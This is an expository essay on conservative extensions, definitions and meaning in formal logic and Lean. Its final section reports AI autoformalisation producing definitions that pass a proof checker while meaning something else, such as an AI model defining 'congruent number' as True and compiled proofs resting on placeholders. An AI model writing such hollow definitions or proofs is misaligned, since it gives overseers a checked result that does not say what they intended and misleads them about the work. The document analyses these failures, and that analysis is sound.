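Both extensions are conservative because both definitions are explicit. In either theory we can prove that the machine reaches state 7, so an operator who asks about state 7 in the base language gets the right answer under either definition. An operator who asks whether every reachable state is safe gets opposite answers from the two theories, even though the proof checker has made no mistake.

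The same words unfold to different sentences under the two definitions, so the two results do not contradict each other. A single Lean file could contain both if the predicates had different names, such as StrictSafe and LooseSafe. A contradiction would arise only if someone added both definitions as axioms about the same predicate, because 7 meets the condition of being below 10 but fails the condition of being different from 7.

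Including the danger in the base theory would not help. Suppose the base language also had a predicate "Dangerous" and an axiom that it holds only of state 7. The loose definition would still be conservative, and we could still use it to prove that every reachable state is safe. No axiom connects the two predicates, although a reader who knows English assumes that a safe state is not dangerous.

The loose theorem also doesn't depend on how the machine moves. If each move added 5 instead of 2, the machine would alternate between states 1 and 6 and never enter state 7. The strict version of the claim would correctly change from refutable to provable, while the loose version is provable for both machines.

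### Validity, conservativity and meaning

When a proof checker accepts a proof, people can confuse three questions: whether the proof is valid, whether the extension leaves the set of theorems in the old vocabulary unchanged, and whether the new term has its intended meaning.

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separated validity from meaning. A reader has to decide whether a file really contains a derivation in the stated logic, and then whether the theorem it proves is the one its author claims. A machine can settle the first question. Pollack argued that it cannot settle the second, because that requires comparing the formal theorem with an informal idea. Conservativity is a third question, about the theory in which the proof takes place. With the ten-state machine, any one of the three can fail while the other two hold.

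Suppose an author adopts the strict definition but overlooks a state and argues that the machine visits only 1, 3, 5 and 9. The definition is good and the extension is conservative, but the kernel rejects the proof because it is invalid. Compilation alone is a weaker test. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit of 44 compiled proofs, all from one AI model on one benchmark, that rejected 19 because they relied on a placeholder instead of a complete proof.

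Suppose instead that the author adopts the strict definition and adds "every reachable state is safe" as an axiom. The word has its intended meaning, and the one-line proof that cites the axiom is valid. But unfolding the definition turns the axiom into a sentence that $T$ refutes, so the extended theory is inconsistent and proves every sentence. *Conservative Definitions for Higher-order Logic with Overloading* (2021), a seminar talk by Gengelbach, Åman Pohjola and Weber, warns that users of proof assistants often write inconsistent axioms by accident.

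The loose definition passes both tests because the proof is valid and the extension is conservative, but the defined term "safe" does not have its ordinary meaning. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that the kernel "only checks proofs, not statements". The researchers used an AI assistant to help write their Lean code, then compared the formal statements with their original results themselves.

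This mistake is easy to make partly because readers and proof checkers treat definitions differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stipulative definition gives a term a meaning without any commitment to how people have used it before. A descriptive definition also aims to match existing usage, so a mismatch counts as an objection to it. A proof checker treats every definition as stipulative, so it accepts "safe" as a name for numbers below 10. Readers usually take the definition as descriptive because they already know the word and want to rely on what they know.

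In *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell called definitions "typographical conveniences", which is close to what the elimination theorem shows. But they also said that the definitions are "what most deserves the reader's prolonged attention", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*. The definitions add nothing to what the theory can prove in the old vocabulary, but a reader who misunderstands them will misunderstand the theorems that use them.

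Pollack expected the gap between formal and informal meaning to cause less trouble as libraries grew. Once mathematicians had accepted formal definitions of the basic notions, they could state new conjectures in those terms, and nobody would need to ask whether a formal statement really expressed Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib comes close to this, since the library had a tested definition of zeta before anyone submitted a proof. A new definition has not been tested in this way, so readers still have to check whether it captures the intended notion.

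### What it costs to unfold everything

A computer can unfold the word "safe" by replacing it with its definition, so readers can read the result instead of trusting the word. This works well for the loose definition, since anyone who knows that state 7 is dangerous will notice that $s < 10$ does not exclude it.

Most useful definitions, however, depend on other definitions. Let $\mathrm{Safe}_0(s)$ be $s \neq 7$, write $\mathrm{next}(s)$ for the state after $s$, and define further predicates by

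$$\mathrm{Safe}_{k+1}(s) \;\leftrightarrow\; \mathrm{Safe}_k(s) \wedge \mathrm{Safe}_k(\mathrm{next}(s)).$$

$\mathrm{Safe}_1(s)$ means that neither $s$ nor the state after it is 7. $\mathrm{Safe}_{30}(s)$ means that the machine is not in state 7 now and will not enter it during the next 30 moves. The property is natural to define, and each definition fits on one line.

Let $a_k$ be the number of times the condition "… ≠ 7" occurs when we unfold $\mathrm{Safe}_k$ completely. Each definition uses the previous one twice, so

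$$a_0 = 1, \qquad a_{k+1} = 2a_k, \qquad a_{30} = 2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824.$$

Someone who read one condition per second without a break would need 34 years to finish.

A computer can handle this text because nearly all of it is repetition. There are only 31 different conditions, one for each number of moves from 0 to 30. The condition "the state after 15 moves is not 7" occurs 155,117,520 times. A program can store each distinct expression once and use a pointer to it wherever it recurs. For the complete unfolding of $\mathrm{Safe}_{30}(s)$, it needs to store only 496 distinct formulas: the 31 conditions and 465 "and" statements that combine them. It can also check each formula once and reuse the result. Pollack describes the same saving for proofs. If each line of a proof cites earlier lines by name, a step used many times needs to appear only once.

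A checker often does not have to unfold the term. If it has already accepted a lemma about $\mathrm{Safe}_{30}$, it can apply the lemma while treating the predicate as a single symbol. This is efficient, but it means a proof can pass without any person or program writing out the statement in base vocabulary.

Expanded sizes in real libraries grow at about the same rate as in this example. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) analysed an October 2025 version of Mathlib with about 464,000 entries. They calculated how many primitive symbols each entry would contain if every reference were expanded. The median roughly doubled with each additional layer of dependence, while the entries themselves typically stayed between 50 and 120 tokens in Lean. The entry with the largest expansion, a result in algebraic geometry, would contain about $10^{104}$ symbols, far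 more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They could calculate this without writing out the expansion, because an entry's expanded size depends only on the expanded sizes of the entries it cites and how often it cites each one.

These figures make theorems look harder to understand than they are, because Aksenov and colleagues also expanded the proofs. A reader can understand what a theorem means without reading its proof or the proofs of anything it depends on. Expanded proofs don't explain the doubling in the ten-state example, which occurs entirely within definitions.

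Still, the growth comes from the method of substitution, and there are shorter ways to express the same property. We can rewrite the definition so that it uses the previous predicate only once:

$$\mathrm{Safe}_{k+1}(s) \;\leftrightarrow\; \forall x\,\bigl((x = s \vee x = \mathrm{next}(s)) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}_k(x)\bigr).$$

After 30 layers, "≠ 7" then occurs once, inside 30 nested "for all" clauses. In *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic*, Avigad (2001) showed that eliminating definitions lengthens proofs at most polynomially in any classical first-order theory that proves there are at least two objects. But a formula with 30 nested quantifiers is hardly easier to understand than the 30 definitions it replaces.

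The more practical alternative is to leave the definitions folded and read them one at a time. Pollack observed that a reader needs only the statement of the theorem, its assumptions, and the definitions on which the statement depends, directly or indirectly. Together these can be short. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a formal proof of a theorem on the convergence of Fourier series. The main statements and all the definitions they need beyond Mathlib are in a single file of 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the project.

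Reading in layers takes work proportional to the number of definitions, far less than reading the full expansion, but it requires the reader to understand each layer before relying on its name in the next. If the first of the 30 safety definitions had used $s < 10$ instead of $s \neq 7$, all the later definitions would look exactly the same. A reader who checked only those and assumed that $\mathrm{Safe}_0$ was right because of its name would repeat the original mistake.

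### Why a short unfolding can still mislead

Even when the complete unfolding fits on one line, people can misread it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a small formal language for describing how a system behaves over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Consider two LTL formulas about the ten-state machine:

- always (eventually ($s \neq 7$))
- eventually (always ($s \neq 7$))

"Always eventually" means that at every moment, the machine is outside state 7 then or later, which is true because it leaves state 7 on the next move. "Eventually always" means that from some moment on, the machine never enters state 7, which is false because it returns there every five moves. Neither formula means that the machine always avoids state 7. A reader could easily mistake one formula for the other, even though neither contains a newly defined predicate.

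In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand LTL through three written surveys and a round where participants talked through their reasoning. They asked what formulas mean in English and whether particular sequences of events satisfy them. Researchers in formal methods, robotics and related fields made similar errors to learners.

*STL* (2023) examined a task closer to an overseer's: judging whether formal specifications in temporal logic would keep a system safe. It concluded that such specifications are not inherently easy for people to interpret, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how easy they are. Both studies are evidence against the assumption that someone with formal training will understand a formula correctly just because it is short and precise. However, they concern temporal logic, so they do not measure how often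 mathematicians misread definitions in Lean.

Conventions for unimportant cases can also mislead readers who understand every symbol. If division by 0 gives 0, as it does in Lean, then this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a theorem:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\;\bigl(x > y \;\wedge\; x/z = y/z\bigr).$$

The theorem that two different numbers can give the same result when divided by the same number $z$ is true only because $z$ can be 0, in which case both results are 0. The unfolded definition of division includes this case explicitly, but the theorem still appears surprising until readers realise that it depends entirely on that case.

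The opposite mistake is to reject a good definition because its unfolding looks wrong. Set theorists define the ordered pair $\langle x, y\rangle$ as the set $\{\{x\}, \{x, y\}\}$. One consequence is that $x$ is a member of a member of $\langle x, y\rangle$, which is not part of the everyday idea of a pair. Mathematicians accept the definition anyway, because it makes two pairs equal exactly when their first components are equal and their second components are equal, which is all they need from the notion. To judge whether the definition is faithful, a reader has to know what people use ordered pairs for, just as a reader of $s < 10$ has to know that state 7 is dangerous.

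## If a new term is fixed only by axioms, does it have one meaning?

Both definitions of "safe" for the ten-state machine were explicit, so a reader could replace the word with a formula. Authors often introduce a term through axioms instead, and rely on those axioms to fix its meaning. Logicians call this an implicit definition. Modern geometry treats "point" and "line" this way.

The axioms for a new term may fix very little about its meaning. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic a predicate $P$ and the single axiom $P(0)$. The extension is conservative, because in any model of arithmetic we can let $P$ hold of every number. Adding $\neg P(0)$ instead is also conservative, because we can let $P$ hold of nothing. Adding both axioms produces a contradiction, but conservativity gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

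The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's remark that conservative definitions never contradict each other is correct if each definition introduces its own term. In first-order logic, if an axiom about a new symbol $P$ and an axiom about a different new symbol $Q$ are each conservative, then adding both is also conservative. This guarantee does not hold when two people write separate axioms for the same $P$ and then combine them.

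The earlier name for an unspecified prime above 100 is just as open. Call it $c$, and write its axiom as $A(c)$. We could go on to add $c = 101$, or $c = 103$, and either would be conservative over arithmetic. With $A(c)$ alone, a theorem about $c$ amounts to a general claim in the base language:

$$T + A(c) \vdash \varphi(c) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad T \vdash \forall x\,\bigl(A(x) \rightarrow \varphi(x)\bigr).$$

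So we can prove that $c$ is odd, because every prime above 100 is odd, but we can neither prove nor refute $c = 101$.

Lean users introduce names like this by applying the axiom of choice to a proof that a suitable object exists. Lean records the result as an ordinary definition, but unfolding it ends at the choice axiom and never reaches a particular prime.

### Tonk, plonk and plink

Some philosophers hold that rules of inference give logical words their whole meaning. On this view, to understand "and" is to know that we may infer "$p$ and $q$" from $p$ together with $q$, and may infer either part from the whole. In 1960 Arthur Prior tested the idea by inventing a connective, "tonk", with two rules:

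- From $p$, infer $p$ tonk $q$.
- From $p$ tonk $q$, infer $q$.

We can infer "2 + 2 = 4 tonk 0 = 1" from "2 + 2 = 4", and then infer "0 = 1" from that. Anyone who accepts the two rules can prove any statement from any other.

Restall (2007), in *Proof Theory and Meaning*, contrasts two replies to Prior. J. T. Stevenson appealed to truth tables. The first rule requires "$p$ tonk $q$" to be true whenever $p$ is true, and the second requires it to be false whenever $q$ is false, so no truth value satisfies both rules when $p$ is true and $q$ is false. Nuel Belnap wanted a reply without truth tables. He observed that we already have views about which inferences are valid before we add a connective, and he required the addition to be conservative over them, meaning that every newly valid inference must contain the new connective. Tonk fails because it makes the step from "2 + 2 = 4" to "0 = 1"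 valid, and that step does not contain tonk.

Belnap then considered a second demand, uniqueness, though he thought it less essential than the first. Suppose we introduce "plonk" with only the rule that we may infer "$A$ plonk $B$" from $B$. This is conservative, because the rule is valid if we read "$A$ plonk $B$" as "$A$ or $B$". But we could also read "$A$ plonk $B$" as "if $A$ then $B$", or as $B$, and the rule would still be valid. Belnap's test for uniqueness is to introduce another connective, "plink", with the same rule and ask whether the two are interchangeable in every inference. They are not, so the rule does not give plonk a single meaning.

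The rules for "and" give it a unique inferential role. Suppose "&" is a second connective with the same rules. From "$A$ & $B$" we can infer $A$ and $B$ separately, then combine them into "$A$ and $B$", and the reverse derivation works the same way. Restall points out that this shows the two connectives have the same inferential role, which may not be enough to give them the same meaning. "But" arguably supports the same inferences as "and", yet we use it differently.

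Both demands depend on the logic we start from. Restall describes a strict system in which we may not infer $q$ from $p$ together with $q$, because $p$ plays no part in the inference. Adding "and" to that system is not conservative, because we can then combine the two premises and extract $q$. Conversely, as Romero Rodríguez notes, tonk makes everything provable only if we may chain inferences together, and Belnap realised that other kinds of logic might tolerate tonk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* adds that philosophers have found problems with treating conservativity as enough to show that a connective exists.

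Philosophers also rely on implicit definitions that fail both demands. The neo-Fregeans want to derive arithmetic from Hume's Principle, that the number of $F$s equals the number of $G$s exactly when the $F$s and $G$s correspond one to one, which they regard as a definition of "the number of". But it lets us prove, for every $n$, that there are at least $n$ objects, so it is not conservative over pure logic. It also leaves some questions about numbers open. Frege complained that it does not determine whether the number of some $F$s might be Julius Caesar.

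### Writing the axioms twice

Belnap's test works for any implicit definition. Let $A(P)$ stand for the axioms about a new predicate $P$, and let $A(P')$ be a copy with $P'$ in place of $P$. The axioms fix $P$ uniquely over the base theory $T$ if

$$T + A(P) + A(P') \;\vdash\; \forall x\,\bigl(P(x) \leftrightarrow P'(x)\bigr).$$

The axiom $P(0)$ fails, since $P$ could hold of every number and $P'$ only of 0. A less obvious failure uses a predicate Alt with the axioms

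$$\mathrm{Alt}(0), \qquad \forall x\,\bigl(\mathrm{Alt}(x+1) \leftrightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{Alt}(x)\bigr).$$

These axioms seem to define the even numbers, because two copies of the new term must agree at 0, therefore at 1, therefore at 2, and so on. But proving that they agree at every number requires induction on a sentence that contains the new terms, and Peano arithmetic has induction only for sentences in its own vocabulary.

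A nonstandard model of arithmetic, which contains elements larger than every ordinary number, shows that we cannot fill the gap. Let Alt hold of all the even elements, and let Alt′ hold of the even elements among the ordinary numbers and the odd elements among the rest. An element and its successor are either both ordinary or both not, so Alt′ alternates as the axioms require. Alt and Alt′ therefore both satisfy the axioms but differ on every element that isn't ordinary. If we add induction for sentences containing Alt, and likewise for Alt′, we can prove that each holds exactly of the numbers of the form $y + y$, so the test succeeds.

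Alessandro Padoa described this kind of argument at a congress in Paris in 1900. To show that we cannot define a term $P$ from the rest of a theory's vocabulary, we find two models of the theory that differ only in how they interpret $P$. If the theory proved $P(x) \leftrightarrow \delta(x)$ for some formula $\delta$ without $P$, then in each model $P$ would hold of exactly the objects that satisfy $\delta$. Those objects are the same in both models, so the two interpretations of $P$ could not differ.

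Hodges (2007), in *Tarski on Padoa's method*, gives an example that Adolf Lindenbaum found in 1926. Suppose we can tell, for points on a line, whether the distance from $a$ to $b$ equals the distance from $c$ to $d$. From this we can define the midpoint of two different points, as the only point equally far from both. One might expect to be able to define "between" as well. Lindenbaum used Padoa's method on the whole line to show that we can't. A smaller version uses only the numbers $p + q\sqrt{2}$ with $p$ and $q$ rational:

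1. Send each number $p + q\sqrt{2}$ to $p - q\sqrt{2}$. This respects addition and subtraction, so it takes equal distances to equal distances.
2. Carry "between" along, so that the image of $a$ counts as between the images of $b$ and $c$ exactly when $a$ was between $b$ and $c$. The new relation satisfies every sentence that the old one did.
3. The two relations differ. In the ordinary sense, 1 lies between 0 and $\sqrt{2}$, so in the new sense 1 lies "between" 0 and $-\sqrt{2}$.

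### Beth's theorem

Padoa also claimed the converse, that we can always find two such models when a term is not definable. Hodges remarks that this claim is false in general, and that Padoa's proof of it was his proof of the correct half with a few words changed. Evert Beth proved in 1953 that the converse holds for first-order theories, so if the axioms of such a theory fix a term uniquely in this sense, some formula of the base language defines it explicitly.

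According to nLab's *Beth definability theorem*, modern proofs rely on the Robinson consistency theorem or on Craig's interpolation theorem. Craig's theorem concerns any sentence $\alpha$ that implies a sentence $\beta$. It provides an intermediate sentence $\theta$, using only non-logical vocabulary that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ share, such that $\alpha$ implies $\theta$ and $\theta$ implies $\beta$. Beth's theorem follows in a few steps:

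1. Suppose the test for uniqueness succeeds. Then for a new name $c$, the axioms $A(P)$ and $A(P')$ together with $P(c)$ imply $P'(c)$. Any proof of this uses finitely many axioms, so we can join them, including those of $T$, into single sentences.
2. Rearrange the implication so that $P$ occurs only on the left and $P'$ only on the right: $A(P) \wedge P(c)$ implies $A(P') \rightarrow P'(c)$.
3. The two sides share only the base language and $c$. By Craig's theorem there is an intermediate sentence $\delta(c)$ in that vocabulary.
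4. The left side implies $\delta(c)$, so under the axioms everything that is $P$ satisfies $\delta$. Now rename $P'$ to $P$ on the right. Under the axioms, everything that satisfies $\delta$ is $P$.

The formula $\delta$ is the explicit definition, and we can eliminate $P$ in the same way as "Even".

First-order axioms therefore fix a new term's meaning in every model of the base theory only if the term can be explicitly defined in the base language. Otherwise, some model of the base theory allows at least two interpretations of the term that satisfy the axioms.

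A theorem about the term is true under every meaning that satisfies the axioms, so having several such meanings does not make the theorem unreliable. But an author and a reader can accept the same axioms, agree on every theorem, and still mean different things by the term. For example, the version of the ten-state machine that moves five states at a time visits only states 1 and 6. Two axioms might govern "safe": state 7 is not safe, and every reachable state is safe. These settle the status of states 1, 6 and 7 but leave the other seven open, so there are $2^7 = 128$ ways to classify the ten states. An operator who later starts the machine in state 5, believing that the axioms guarantee that it is safe, would be mistaken, because state 5 is safe under only some of those classifications.

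### Where the dilemma does not apply

Beth's theorem concerns all models of a theory, including infinite ones, and it fails if we consider only finite models. For example, in finite rows of points ordered by the relation "to the left of", let $P$ hold of the first point and every second point after it. This fixes $P$ in every finite row, but no single first-order formula using only "to the left of" defines $P$ in rows of every length.

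The theorem also fails in second-order logic, where "for all" may range over sets. Hodges gives a counterexample based on second-order arithmetic, whose models are all copies of the natural numbers. The language has only countably many formulas, so some set $X$ of numbers is not definable in it. Add a predicate $R$, an axiom $R(n)$ for each $n$ in $X$, and an axiom $\neg R(n)$ for every other $n$. These axioms fix the interpretation of $R$, but no formula defines it. However, no computer program could list the axioms, because any set that a program can list is definable in arithmetic.

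Alfred Tarski showed that if we can write the axioms as one second-order formula $A$, and can prove the two copies equal, the dilemma returns with a very easy proof. An explicit definition is

$$P(x) \;\leftrightarrow\; \exists X\,\bigl(A(X) \wedge X(x)\bigr),$$

or "$x$ belongs to a set that satisfies the axioms". HOL and Lean users can write such definitions because their logics allow quantification over predicates.

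People also give words meaning in ways that no axiom captures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who looks at a branch and announces, "let the insect on that branch be called 'Charlie'." If the speaker can see only one insect, the name refers to that one, even if the branch holds many others and the old language cannot single it out. Saul Kripke described a related case in which we introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders. The description fixes who the name refers to but is not the name's meaning, since the man who committed the murders might never have done so. These definitions can succeed where axioms fail because they use facts about the speaker's surroundings that are unavailable to a proof checker.

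In the ordinary natural numbers, only the set of even numbers satisfies the axioms for Alt. Mathematicians might likewise answer that Alt is unambiguous, because those are the numbers they are talking about. But first-order axioms do not distinguish the ordinary numbers from nonstandard models, and philosophers disagree about what does.

### A truth predicate that accepts absurd sentences

Truth is the best-studied example of a term that we can add conservatively but cannot define. We can assign a number to every sentence of arithmetic, so a predicate of numbers can serve as "is a true sentence of arithmetic". Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines it. Logicians therefore add a new predicate $\mathrm{Tr}$ with axioms that determine the truth of a long sentence from the truth of shorter ones:

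$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Tr}(\neg\varphi) &\leftrightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{Tr}(\varphi),\\
\mathrm{Tr}(\varphi \vee \psi) &\leftrightarrow \mathrm{Tr}(\varphi) \vee \mathrm{Tr}(\psi),\\
\mathrm{Tr}(\exists x\,\varphi(x)) &\leftrightarrow \text{for some } n,\ \mathrm{Tr}(\varphi(n)),
\end{aligned}$$

with similar axioms for "and" and "for all". A further axiom covers the shortest sentences, such as equations. Logicians call these the compositional axioms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) explains, they are conservative over Peano arithmetic if we do not extend induction to sentences containing $\mathrm{Tr}$.

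Over the ordinary numbers, the axioms give every sentence the right truth value, since each sentence is finite and we can work up from its parts. A nonstandard model also contains "sentences" whose length is a nonstandard number. *Pathologies in satisfaction classes* (Abdul-Quader and Łełyk, 2023) studies how $\mathrm{Tr}$ can behave on them. Let $D_1$ be the sentence $0 \neq 0$, and let $D_{n+1}$ be "$D_n$ or $0 \neq 0$". Each $D_n$ only repeats the same falsehood, but in some models of the compositional axioms, $\mathrm{Tr}$ holds of $D_a$ for some nonstandard number $a$.

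The axioms allow this. Since $0 \neq 0$ is false, the axiom for "or" implies that if $D_a$ is true then so is $D_{a-1}$, and therefore $D_{a-2}$, and so on. We would reach a contradiction at $D_1$, but there are infinitely many steps between a nonstandard number and 1, so we never get there by applying the axiom finitely many times.

### Why every proof is safe but some models do not expand

The compositional axioms are conservative in the sense of proofs but not in the sense of models. Kotlarski, Krajewski and Lachlan proved in 1981 that a predicate $\mathrm{Tr}$ satisfying these axioms can be added to any countable, recursively saturated model of arithmetic. Recursive saturation concerns lists that a computer could generate, where each list gives requirements on an element and may mention finitely many other elements. If each finite part of such a list is met by some element of the model,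 then the model must contain a single element that meets the whole list.

Conservativity follows by almost the same argument as when every model can be expanded. Any sentence that Peano arithmetic does not prove is false in some countable model. That model has a countable, recursively saturated extension in which the same sentences of arithmetic are true. We can add $\mathrm{Tr}$ to this extension, and the unproved sentence is still false there.

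The argument has to replace the original model with a larger one. In some nonstandard models, every element is the only one satisfying some formula. For any finite number of the requirements "$x$ is not the element that the first formula singles out", "$x$ is not the element that the second formula singles out", and so on, such a model has an element that meets them. No element meets them all, so the model is not recursively saturated. A theorem of Lachlan's implies that no such nonstandard model can be given a predicate that satisfies the compositional axioms.

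### What induction for the truth predicate changes

If we allow induction on sentences containing $\mathrm{Tr}$, we can prove that all the absurd disjunctions are false, because $D_1$ is false and if $D_n$ is false then so is $D_{n+1}$. But the theory is no longer conservative. We can now prove by induction on the length of a proof that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, Peano arithmetic does not prove it. This is a purely arithmetical statement of Peano arithmetic's consistency, which by Gödel's theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove if it is consistent.

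Much weaker principles have the same effect. Abdul-Quader and Łełyk report that it is enough to add the principle that every true disjunction, however long, has a true member. The resulting theory is as strong as the theory with induction for formulas in which every quantifier has an upper bound, and that theory already proves that all theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. The reverse principle, that a disjunction with a true member is true, is conservative. It holds even in models where every disjunction of nonstandard length counts as true, whatever its members.

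So the principle about true disjunctions, which most people would regard as part of what "true" means, is incompatible with conservativity over Peano arithmetic. This matters to deflationists, who hold that truth is only a device for generalising and has no explanatory power of its own. Horsten, Shapiro and Ketland argued that a deflationary theory of truth should therefore be conservative. By that standard, a deflationist has to do without the principle. Others, including Field, have disputed that the standard is fair.

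Even full induction does not fix $\mathrm{Tr}$ uniquely in the sense of Beth's theorem. If it did, arithmetic would have a formula that defines truth, contrary to Tarski's result. To prove by induction on the complexity of sentences that two copies, $\mathrm{Tr}$ and $\mathrm{Tr}'$, agree, we need induction for a formula containing both predicates. But the axioms for each copy provide induction only for formulas without the other copy. The proof works if we take induction to hold for any vocabulary we may ever add. Restall found a similar condition for "for all". Two quantifiers with the same rules are equivalent only if the names that work with one also work with the other.

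A stronger base theory removes the problem for this notion. Lean users can quantify over sets of numbers, so they can explicitly define truth for sentences of first-order arithmetic and prove that the definition satisfies all of these principles.

### The Ramsey sentence and Newman's objection

If the axioms do not single out one meaning for $P$, we could stop treating $P$ as the name of a particular property and claim only that some property satisfies the axioms. Frank Ramsey proposed this for the theoretical terms of science in 1929. The Ramsey sentence of $A(P)$ is

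$$\exists X\, A(X).$$

The Ramsey sentence of $A(P)$ contains only base vocabulary and has exactly the same consequences in the base language as $A(P)$. An advocate of Ramsey's approach can use "electron" freely in calculations without claiming to know which things electrons are.

If adding $A(P)$ is conservative in the sense of models, then in every model of the base theory, some set satisfies the axioms. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true in all of these models and adds nothing to the base theory. For the axiom $P(0)$, the Ramsey sentence is "some set contains 0".

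Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, had raised this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's book *The Analysis of Matter*. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning that we know the pattern of the relations among physical things but not what those relations are. Newman replied that any collection of the right size has relations with any given pattern. Suppose someone claims that some relation arranges the ten objects in a closed box in a line. We can list ten objects in 3,628,800 orders, and each order is such a relation, whether or not it has anything to do with where the objects are, so we learn from the claim only that the box contains ten objects.

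Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. He said he had not meant to claim that we know only structure, and that he had assumed some direct knowledge of how our perceptions connect with physical events, such as by overlapping in space and time.

A common reply follows the same line by keeping some familiar vocabulary in the axioms. In the original ten-state machine, take the axioms "state 7 is not safe" and "every reachable state is safe". Their Ramsey sentence is

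$$\exists X\,\Bigl(\neg X(7) \wedge \forall s\,\bigl(\mathrm{Reach}(s) \rightarrow X(s)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

This is not trivial, because such a set exists exactly when the machine never reaches state 7. The sentence is therefore false for the original machine. But we learn from it only that state 7 is unreachable, which we could have stated without the word "safe". William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that the same holds for science. If we keep the observational terms and apply Ramsey's method to the rest, we are left with little more than the claim that the theory's observable consequences are true and that enough unobserved things exist.

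David Lewis preferred to let $X$ stand only for properties that mark real similarities, which he called natural properties. This excludes arbitrary sets, and so rules out Newman's arbitrary orderings of the objects in the box. Hilary Putnam had argued that any condition we add to a theory to narrow its interpretation is just more theory, open to reinterpretation like the rest. Lewis answered that naturalness limits which interpretations are eligible whether or not any theory mentions it, so it is not a further axiom about our words.

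## How do definitions and statements written by AI go wrong although the proof is accepted?

An explicit definition fixes what a new term means, but that meaning may be the wrong one. Programmers who verify software face the same problem when they write a specification, a formal requirement that a program has to meet. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists of numbers and specifies that, for every input list, no number in the output is larger than the number after it.

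A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets the specification, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order. The proof takes one line, and a proof checker accepts it. The company has made a specification error, which is a formal requirement that a program can meet without doing what the company intended.

The company might add that a number must occur in the output exactly when it occurs in the input. A program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. If the specification instead requires every number to occur equally often in both lists, the only correct output for each input is the one the company wants.

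A wrong definition is a specification error placed inside a word. We could use the company's first requirement to define what it means for a program $f$ to sort:

$$\mathrm{Sorts}(f) \;\leftrightarrow\; \forall L\;\, \mathrm{Ascending}(f(L)),$$

where $L$ ranges over lists. "This program sorts" is then a theorem about the program that always returns the empty list. Someone who reads the specification has the faulty requirement in front of them, but someone who reads the theorem has to look up the definition to find it. The definition is explicit and therefore conservative. Without using the word "sorts", we can still prove that the program turns 3, 1, 2 into the empty list.

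### Wrong definitions that pass the test

AI systems now write many formal definitions through autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a language such as Lean. The crudest failure is a placeholder definition. A congruent number is a whole number that is the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. The triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 makes 6 congruent, but Fermat proved that 1 is not. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, reports that an AI model defined "congruent number" as True. Under that definition, "1 is a congruent number" unfolds to True and needs no argument. The extension is still conservative, because the definition is explicit. Fermat's result about triangles remains provable in the old vocabulary, but nothing connects it to the new word.

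Default values can make a definition wrong even when it looks right on paper. Lean sets $1/0 = 0$, and Mathlib similarly sets the inverse of a singular matrix (a square matrix with no inverse) to 0. Engineers use the number $\lVert A\rVert \cdot \lVert A^{-1}\rVert$, where $\lVert A\rVert$ measures the size of the matrix $A$, to estimate how much errors may grow when they solve equations with $A$. This number is at least 1 if $A$ has an inverse, and by convention it is infinite if $A$ is singular. Suppose an AI defines $A$ as "well-conditioned" if the number is at most 1,000. In Lean, the number is 0 for every singular matrix, so the worst matrices count as well-conditioned. The default value was part of the base language before anyone defined "well-conditioned", and the new definition only abbreviates a formula that contains it.

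Authors can also drop a hypothesis from a definition. If a definition of "prime" requires only that a number have no divisors except 1 and itself, then 1 is prime, because the definition omits the condition that the number exceed 1. This definition is also explicit, and therefore conservative. Dropping a hypothesis from a theorem often makes it false and so impossible to prove, as with the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros, whereas dropping one from a definition makes the definition easier to satisfy.

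An axiom that leaves out a condition can also be conservative. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists among common errors an axiom of the form "everything is $Q$" where the original text had "every $P$ is $Q$". For example, the rule "everyone with a licence may drive" might be translated as "everyone may drive". If "may drive" is a new predicate, this axiom is conservative, because in any model we can let the predicate hold of everyone.

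Half of an equivalence may go missing. If we replace "if and only if" with "only if" in the definition of evenness, we get

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\mathrm{Even}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\; x = y + y\bigr).$$

This is conservative because Even could be true of no numbers, which is also why we can no longer prove that 4 is even. When the error occurs in a theorem, the remaining half may be true, correctly proved and stated in familiar words. Conservativity limits what an extension can prove, so checking for it cannot detect a theorem that is weaker than readers expect.

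The least visible error is to pack assumptions into a structure that nothing satisfies. A structure in Lean is a type whose members bundle objects with proofs about them. For the original ten-state machine, we could define a "safety certificate" as a set of states together with a proof that the set contains every state the machine reaches and a proof that it does not contain state 7. We can then prove that for every safety certificate, the machine never enters state 7. But the machine does enter state 7, so no safety certificates exist, and the theorem is true only because it has no cases to cover.

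Defining the structure is harmless because defining a type does not assert that it has members. An axiom asserting that a safety certificate exists would make the theory inconsistent, but Lean would list that axiom for any theorem that used it. A theorem that begins "for every safety certificate" makes the same assumption without an axiom, so nothing unusual appears in the list.

### How often does a compiled statement mean something else?

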